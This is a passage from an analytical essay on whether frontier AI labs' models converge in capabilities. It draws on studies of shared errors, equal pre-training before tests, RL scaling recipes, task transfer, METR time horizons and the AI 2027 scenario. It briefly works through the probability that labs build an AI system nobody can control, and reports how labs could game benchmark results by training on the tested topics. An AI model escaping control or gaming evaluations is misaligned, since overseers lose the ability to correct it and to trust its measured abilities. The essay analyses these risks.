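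Researchers can remove suspect items and recalculate the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did something similar for Fermi estimation, in which a model makes a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty answers weren't the main cause. Faulty answers may matter more on other tests. In one science question reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models answered D, but the official answer was B. The models may share a misconception, or the official answer may be wrong.

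Difficulty explains at least some of the overlap in coding. Before any of the top entries existed, human annotators estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified task would take an engineer. They gave estimates of less than 15 minutes for 49% of the tasks that all top ten entries later solved, compared with 14% (about seven) of the tasks that none solved. Those seven or so tasks are worth checking for faults, since the annotators thought they were easy.

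Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice tests, while harder questions raised similarity only slightly. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, might not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

Adjusting for difficulty is hard because researchers often measure it by how many other models fail. If those models learned from the same data, the adjustment also removes the effect of shared data. Using very different models removes too little of the effect of difficulty. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between leading judges hardly changed after an adjustment based on open-weight judges. But the two groups shared few errors, so the open-weight judges' failures were a poor guide to what the leading judges found hard.

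Human results avoid this circularity, and in computer use they suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In OS-Omni, people completed about 75% of the iPhone tasks and 80% of the Mac tasks, close to their overall average of 77%. The best model results were 42% on iPhone and 54% on Mac. But on Linux, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did better than people. Since the Apple tasks were evidently not much harder for people, the models' shared weakness on them probably comes from how labs train them. Shen and colleagues note that these tasks need Apple hardware, which may also make practice environments for them harder to build. It is equally possible that labs cared more about other systems.

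It is therefore difficult to tell from results on individual tasks whether labs share data or share targets. If two models give the same unusual wrong answer, that is better evidence of shared data or copying, because labs that merely aim at the same skill have no reason to teach their models the same mistake. Shared successes are more ambiguous, since labs with the same target tend to look for the same data. Liu and colleagues tested for memorisation, one effect of shared data, by checking whether the top entries did better on older tasks, which had been public for longer. They found no detectable relationship, although a task's age is only a rough guide to whether a model saw its solution in training.

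Researchers could learn more about why coding agents fail on the same task by comparing their failed solutions. If two agents make the same strange edit, they probably learned it from a common source, but a bug that they miss in different ways may have been too hard for both.

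## Experiments that vary the training method or the training task

An experimenter can choose how models are trained and change one thing at a time. People who compare models that labs have already trained can't do this, so they can rarely tell why two models are alike.

### A two-by-two design

The most direct test would combine two training methods with two targets. An experimenter could train a separate copy of one pre-trained model for each combination of method (A or B) and target (coding or legal drafting), keeping the computing budget and everything else the same. The experimenter would then test every copy on a wide range of tasks, including some that none of the copies had practised. The table uses invented numbers to show how similar the copies' capability profiles might be if targets matter most. A score of 0 means unrelated strengths and 1 means identical strengths.

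| | Same target | Different targets |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Different methods | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Sharing a target raises the average similarity from 0.375 to 0.875 here, while sharing a method raises it only from 0.60 to 0.65. If methods mattered most, the 0.40 for a shared method alone and the 0.85 for a shared target alone would be swapped. If one underlying ability explained everything, all four numbers would be high, and the copies would improve even on tasks none of them had practised. Shared pre-training data could also make all four numbers high, so the experimenter would have to repeat the experiment with models pre-trained on different data to tell the two explanations apart.

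The first cell of the table requires two runs of the same recipe. These runs differ a little because a model's attempts during RL are partly random. Their similarity is about the most we could expect from any other pair of runs.

No frontier lab could run the whole design with its flagship models. It doesn't know its rivals' methods in detail, and its engineers would probably get better results from the method they know, so their experience would look like an effect of the method itself. The lab would also have to train half of the models for tasks it didn't want to build products for. The experiment would be extremely expensive if the methods included pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), only 3.75%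 of the model's pre-training compute. Pre-training therefore took the equivalent of about 2.7 million GPU-hours.

### Giving every model the same preparation

An approach that takes less compute is to train finished models from different developers further on the same task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 open models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They suspected that some models scored well because their developers had trained them on the kind of question in the tests. This makes scores hard to compare, though they don't regard it as cheating, since the training data needn't include the test's own questions.

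They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. To compare models with equal pre-training budgets, they fitted the formula

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute, α is how fast accuracy rises with compute, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

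Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from this training, presumably because many of the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

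The experimenters also produced the advantage themselves by training copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the experimenters trained both groups further, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Much of what the newer models had learned was the test format. On ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, newer and older models did equally well when the experimenters scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points. After the experimenters trained all the models on the MMLU material, the lead fell to 1.4 points.

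Equal preparation also removed the apparent differences between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia family scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with pre-training compute in nearly the same way, and compute was the main difference left between them. With θ now almost zero, the formula accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores.

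Models from different developers with equal pre-training compute reached the same level once they had practised the same task, which is close to what we would expect if shared targets cause convergence. But the models also practised on the same data, so shared inputs could explain the result too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly answers this objection. It prepared models through RL without a set of training examples, after which their rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark agreed much more closely. Another limitation is that Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 are all transformers that learned to predict text, so comparing them tests differences in data and size more than in method.

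Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea from levels to profiles. They took 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks, covering subjects such as language, common sense, mathematics and medicine, and trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. They then measured how far two benchmarks agree about the order of the models:

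τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order 76% of the time without the extra training and 88% with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including many from unrelated subjects. For example, the average τ between mathematics and medicine rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

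Principal component analysis gave a similar result. The first component accounted for 70% of the variance without equal preparation and 86% with it. For the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Models with more pre-training compute tend to score higher on this component. Many of the differences between these models' profiles therefore came from what they had been trained on, and a single dimension accounted for most of the remaining variation.

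The finding supports a combination of two explanations. A model's general ability seems to determine how well it can learn any of these tasks, while its developer's targets determine which tasks it does well without further training. But the finding doesn't prove that we live in Burnham's "deep" world, because the general dimension could consist of many separate abilities that all grow with model size, as Kearns argued.

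The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. As with Epoch AI's correlations, comparing models of such different sizes makes the agreement look stronger than it would be among rivals of the same generation. This affects the results both with and without preparation, so it can't easily explain why agreement increases with preparation. Some of the increase may come from weak models that guess at first, which makes their order mostly random, and become less random with preparation.

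However, preparation doesn't seem to have created the common order. Before the extra training, Zhang and colleagues measured how well models that had received only pre-training predicted new text. The models' ranking on this measure agreed well with their benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average τ of 0.78.

None of the 24 benchmarks tests coding agents or computer use. Most are multiple-choice tests, where a little practice can raise scores a lot. A long programming job requires much more than familiarity with the format, and labs with different methods might not become equally good at it as easily.

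Labs have a reason to prepare unequally for tests, because a higher score attracts attention no matter how it was achieved. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this as a game between developers and proves that the game has no Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks. If the evaluator tunes every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

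### Varying the RL recipe

Khatri and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the training recipe. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000 to test it, with 16 attempts at each. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They described each recipe's progress by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M/C)ᴮ]

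R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two recipes both start at 0.30 and have a ceiling of 0.60 and a B of 1. The first gets halfway to the ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours and the second after 6,000. After 18,000 GPU-hours, the first scores 0.57 and the second 0.525. The second needs 54,000 GPU-hours to reach 0.57.

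Real recipes differed in both their speed and their ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer with greater numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. That rise is well beyond the margin of error of about 0.02 that they estimated from three runs of one recipe. Two newer loss functions also had much higher ceilings than the one in DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. By contrast, generating new attempts more efficiently while the model was still learning from earlier ones mainly saved time.

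ScaleRL, a recipe that combines the best training choices, had a performance ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of four established recipes, including DeepSeek's and MiniMax's. Labs that adopted different published recipes would therefore have reached different levels of performance, even with the same target and unlimited computing power.

But the differences shrank once the recipe was good. Khatri and colleagues reverted one choice at a time to its older version, left the rest of ScaleRL unchanged, and used 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Greater precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this setting, though it still helped a larger one. Even DAPO's loss function reached nearly the same ceiling as its replacement. The choices seem to compensate for one another, perhaps because several of them prevent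 the same kind of instability.

Labs that keep fixing faults in their own recipes could therefore reach similar performance with different combinations of techniques. Their released models might still differ, because labs rarely train until performance levels off. In the example, the slower recipe is 4.5 points behind after 18,000 GPU-hours, although both recipes have the same ceiling.

The choice of starting model can matter more than the training method. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. This fits the equal-preparation experiments, in which pre-training compute explained most of the remaining differences between models.

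All these recipes are variants or close relatives of GRPO. The results are also averages, so two recipes with the same ceiling might solve different problems. The study is therefore good evidence about capability levels, but not about capability profiles or errors.

### Training on one kind of task and testing on others

If training a model on one kind of work also improves its performance on another, a lab's choice of training task matters less. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks covered documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work, but no software engineering. The researchers then tested the model on both office work and programming.

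| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks held back from training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the model solved about 192 of 731 tasks after the training, compared with 150 before. It solved 77 tasks it had previously failed and failed about 35 it had previously solved. A split this lopsided would be very unlikely if the training had made no difference.

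The model had apparently learned better working habits. It ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its changes added about 75% fewer lines of code than before. In one programming task, the original model checked that its new functions worked but missed other code that still called the old ones. The trained model searched for that code and updated it. In an office task about a library catalogue, the trained model checked that it had extracted every record, while the original model relied on an incomplete list.

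Ritchie and colleagues point out that they did only one training run and had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of coding, so we don't know how much more a coding target would have added. Before the RL, they also trained the model on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6 at the office tasks, so it may have picked up some of its habits from that rival model through distillation. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if office tasks prove widely valuable.

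The transfer was useful but limited. Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro in July. It is a very different model, but the gap suggests that training on office work alone won't produce a leading coding agent.

Other training has made models worse at tasks they weren't trained on. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, on one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In preliminary runs, training raised the model's scores in the environment used for training but lowered them in others.

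Surface resemblance between tasks did not predict transfer well. The household and laboratory tasks both involve finding and handling objects, yet training on Sokoban led to better laboratory performance than training on the household tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues found that transfer was best from environments that gave the model a lot of information to process and required long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, but the researchers also tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training. The model then did better in other environments.

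The training method also affected transfer. Step-by-step reasoning during RL didn't always raise scores in the training environment, but it helped the model keep its abilities elsewhere. Liu, Guan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huan and colleagues, who found that RL preserves more ability on other tasks than training on worked examples does. Two labs that train for coding with different methods could therefore reach the same level in coding but have different strengths in law or medicine.

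Pre-training data may explain why some skills transfer better than others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, finds that training on other subjects helps models a lot in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, but very little in abstract logic, which is rarer. If the survey is right about the cause, shared pre-training data would help make labs' models alike even where their RL targets differ. The survey also warns that training only on very hard problems, such as competition mathematics, can damage performance on simpler coding tests.

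The positive and negative results don't necessarily conflict. Ritchie and colleagues trained a larger model on 27 categories of work, while Liu, Guan and colleagues trained a small one on a single environment at a time. Varied training may produce transfer, as the reader who replied to Patel's essay suggested, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this. The results do suggest that skills are partly separate, since practising one task can make a model worse at others, and partly shared, since training on office work can improve programming.

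### A smaller version of the full design

Researchers could run the two-by-two design on a small model. Testing two methods on two targets, with two runs of each combination, would take eight runs. If each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, as in the tests of ScaleRL, the total would be 128,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of what Khatri and colleagues used. The actual total would probably be higher, because a coding agent has to wait for programs to run and a computer-use agent has to wait for screens to load.

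The result might not hold for frontier models such as Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many parameters as the model that Khatri and colleagues mostly used. It might also change with longer training. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes that look better at first can fall behind later, and Liu, Guan and colleagues trained for 150 steps, whereas the longest ScaleRL run lasted 7,400. Open recipes may also lack whatever makes the closed labs' methods different.

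None of these studies trained a model to operate a computer through the screen and then tested its programming, or the reverse, though the office tasks included some browser automation. Coding and computer use would be the most informative pair to test, because if training on either greatly improved the other, labs could become alike in both even if each had chosen only one.

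## What convergence implies for forecasts

Suppose five labs are each trying to build an agent that can do a month of software work alone. If their methods are independent, at least one attempt may well go unusually fast, so a forecaster should expect the first success sooner than if only one lab were trying. If all five rely on the same method, they will mostly be fast or slow together, and the extra labs will bring the expected date forward much less.

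### The gain from having several labs

Suppose each lab's result follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two labs' results have the same correlation ρ. We can then write lab i's result as

xᵢ = μ + σ[√ρ z + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ]

Here z is the luck that all the labs share, and eᵢ is lab i's own luck. These are independent standard normal variables, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shared luck moves every lab by the same amount and averages zero, so only the labs' own luck puts the best lab above the mean on average:

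expected best of N = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × m(N)

The term m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables, about 1.16 for five labs. The formula also works for dates, because the earliest of five dates is, on average, as far before the mean as the latest is after it. The last two columns of the table assume that each lab's date of success has a standard deviation of two years.

| Correlation between labs | Gain of the best of five over the mean | Expected first success | Standard deviation of that date |
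|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 standard deviations | 2.3 years before the mean date | 1.3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.6 years before | 1.7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.7 years before | 1.9 years |

A high correlation makes the first success later, and its date harder to predict, because a shared delay holds up every lab.

With two independent labs, the best result is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average. That is higher than with five labs whose results have a correlation of 0.9, and it would take 17 such labs to match it. The number of distinct methods can therefore matter more than the number of labs, provided the unusual methods are about as likely to work as the usual one. Most of the labs that reject the usual method haven't yet shown that their own is as likely to work, and several aren't aiming at coding.

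### When one obstacle stops everyone

A shared method might also stop working altogether, which a normal distribution doesn't capture well. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the common method fails for everyone. Otherwise, each of five labs succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The probability that at least one succeeds is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.68

Each lab's own chance of success is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Five independent labs with the same individual chance would do better:

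1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88

With a common method, adding labs can never raise the probability above 0.70. With independent methods, it keeps rising towards 1.

A forecaster also learns more from one lab's failure when the labs share a method. If four of the five have failed, the fifth lab's chance of success drops from 0.35 to about 0.06, because the shared method has probably failed. If the labs' methods were independent, it would stay at 0.35.

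A common obstacle needn't stop every lab for long if the labs have another way to improve, as they did in 2025. In *AI in 2025*, Gavin Leech (2025) writes that large pre-training runs, such as those for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and 4, disappointed people. He thinks pre-training still worked, but that the largest models were too hard to serve to customers and that extra post-training was about 30 times as efficient. Labs put more into RL instead, and progress continued.

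RL may reach a limit too. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that progress on long software tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that is right, every lab that has relied on expanding RL could slow down at about the same time.

Labs share hardware limits only in part. Leech cites Vladimir Nesov, an AI hardware forecaster who expects that Nvidia's systems won't be able to support the next very large jump in pre-training until late 2028. Google's own chips might support it in late 2026. Two labs with the same training recipe could therefore face different delays if they use different chips.

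Nobody seems to have measured the correlation needed for these calculations. Error overlap can't be used instead, because it measures whether finished models fail the same test items, not whether the labs' next training runs will fall short of expectations together.

### Shared and separate risks

The same arithmetic applies if "success" in the example means building a system that nobody can control. The chance that at least one lab does so is then 68% with a common method and 88% with independent methods. This supports the online argument that labs with unusual methods add separate risks, at least if every lab has the same individual risk.

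But the expected number of labs that build such a system is 1.75 whether they share a method or use independent ones. When at least one lab builds such a system, the average number that do is about 2.6 with a common method and 2.0 with independent methods. Similarity makes the world safer if a single disaster would be final, as extinction would be. If each lab's failure adds to the harm, similarity leaves the expected harm unchanged but makes several failures at once more likely. Those could be harder to recover from, since a government that wanted to replace one lab's faulty model might find the same fault in the others.

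Labs are also unlikely to be equally risky. A lab might choose an unusual method because it's easier to control, and replacing a conventional lab with one like this could lower the total risk. Labs with the same method can also differ in how carefully they test and release their models, so one reckless lab could cause a disaster that the others avoid. Shared failures do reduce the number of separate chances of disaster, but this isn't enough to show that similar labs are safer.

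### What METR's time horizon measures

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a trend in software, which all the leading labs train for. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It isn't the length of time for which a model can work alone. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

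ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates. The horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. In METR's original data, β averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute one.

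METR (2026) reports that the longest time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

Individual measurements are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A correction that METR (2026) described in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't reliably measure how far beyond that the newest models have gone.

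The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

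The range of tasks is a bigger problem for forecasts about other work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the suite has 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five research-engineering projects, and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. By comparison, GDPval, a test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

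*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving that year. The topics of these tasks were public, and many of the tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A lab could lengthen its model's time horizon by buying practice tasks in those fields, even if it wanted them for other reasons. A METR employee replied that other ways of fitting the curve also give an exponential trend. That answers the statistical objection but not the concern about the choice of tasks.

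One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), accepts that the choice of tasks is a problem. Labs can turn any task that a computer can grade into an RL environment. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the labs train on, which is hard.

### How far the trend extends to other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

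Computer use was therefore about two years behind software in 2025, although several labs were already training for it. One possible reason was poor mouse control, to which *OSWorld* attributes 75% of the failures in its examples. Models have since improved at longer tasks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models score highly on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 tasks that can involve several programs and websites. These scores don't provide a time horizon, but they suggest computer use has continued to improve as METR expected.

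METR is more cautious about the rest of the economy and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its benchmarks mostly don't cover the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

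*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) links the speed of progress to Wei's rule that AI is easier to train for a task if the result is easier to verify. Progress in software would then be a poor guide to progress in jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the work was good. In some fields, how long a task takes may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives the example of persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, which is hard for reasons other than the hours it takes.

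Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of other work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew 6,648 tasks from a US government list of job tasks, had a selection of 41 models attempt examples, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the results. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The best models succeeded on about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Average success across all the models ranged from 50% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, a field the labs have shown little interest in.

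Task length affected success rates much less than in METR's data. When tasks were ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60% to about 53%, whereas with METR's usual slope it would fall to about 17%.

Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. But task length made little difference to success in their data, so a small rise in success corresponds to a huge rise in length. Success took about 15 months to rise from 60% to 70%. If success fell with length as steeply as METR found, the same change in the odds would be less than one doubling of length, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

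In METR's data, horizons grew about sixfold in nine months during 2025, enough to raise the success rate on a typical software task from 50% to about 82%. Models therefore improved across many kinds of work, but apparently several times faster on the software tasks that labs train for. This fits Leech's impression that models improved in 2025 at what labs had optimised them for, such as coding, and not hugely at everything else.

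The comparison is rough because the two studies define success differently. Mertens and colleagues also left out physical work and any task for which GPT-4 predicted that AI would reduce the time needed by less than 10%. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on their tasks by 2030, but they regard this as an upper bound because progress may slow.

Having more labs does less to make progress likely in a field that none of them trains for. Five labs that train for coding make five attempts at it, but if none trains for nursing, all five depend on skills carrying over from other training. If those skills don't carry over, every lab's models will do poorly at nursing. A forecast for a neglected field should therefore change quickly if even one lab starts to train for it, especially if rivals tend to follow.

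### The widening lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a leading company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. According to Leech, the scenario had OpenBrain's lead starting to grow by late 2025, because its models would help it find better training data and algorithms, which would produce better models.

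Leech saw no such lead in December 2025. OpenAI, which had once led, was at about the same level as several other labs. He called this "weak evidence" that model-generated data and automated AI research weren't yet good enough to have the effect the scenario described.

No lab has visibly pulled away in 2026 either. The leaders have kept overtaking each other, and in May even open-weight models were only four months behind, which is near the lower end of the gap between OpenBrain and its rivals.

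If automation speeds up AI labs equally, they can all make faster progress without any of them pulling ahead. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools sped up engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and later by about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A lead could also be hard to see from outside. Leech suggests that if labs focused on automating AI research, most users might notice better coding and little else. He also points to an experimental OpenAI model that won at mathematics and programming olympiads in 2025 but remained unreleased for months. The public results are therefore stronger evidence against the scenario's timing than against its claim that automated research could eventually widen a lead.

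### Whether automated research would widen leads

How much a lead grows depends on how much of the research process AI can speed up. Suppose a lab spends half its research time on engineering and half waiting for experiments on a fixed supply of chips. If AI makes its engineering 1.6 times as fast, its research as a whole becomes about 1.23 times as fast. A rival with the same split whose engineering becomes 1.4 times as fast does research about 1.17 times as fast. Over a year, the first lab gains less than one month of progress on its rival, measured at the pace before either had AI tools.

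Even if engineering became 10 times as fast at one lab and 5 times as fast at the other, the faster lab would gain only about two months in a year. But if waiting for experiments took up just a tenth of the original research time, it would gain about 20 months. Much of the disagreement about leads therefore comes from different views of how much a limited supply of chips slows research.

*AI 2027* predicts that chips will be less of an obstacle than sceptics expect. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently, and attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. A lab with the best automated researcher could find more efficient methods, use them to build a better researcher, and keep both to itself, so its lead would compound.

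Others expect methods to keep spreading. One critic of *AI 2027* objected to treating a single company as the front-runner, because the real labs are close together and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Automation could speed up copying, because a rival would need little more than a rumour of a technique to catch up if an agent could implement and test it in a day. Automated researchers at different labs might also propose similar experiments, since current models already give similar answers to open-ended requests.

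Automation could make methods less likely to spread through researchers changing labs, though. A model that does research can't resign and join a rival, and a lab can refuse to sell access to its best one. As models do more of the research, fewer employees may know how the newest methods work.

If the leading lab pulls further ahead, a forecaster should give most weight to its progress, because the other labs will add little to the chance of an early success. If methods spread between labs, several others should succeed soon after the first, and an obstacle that stops one lab is more likely to stop the rest.
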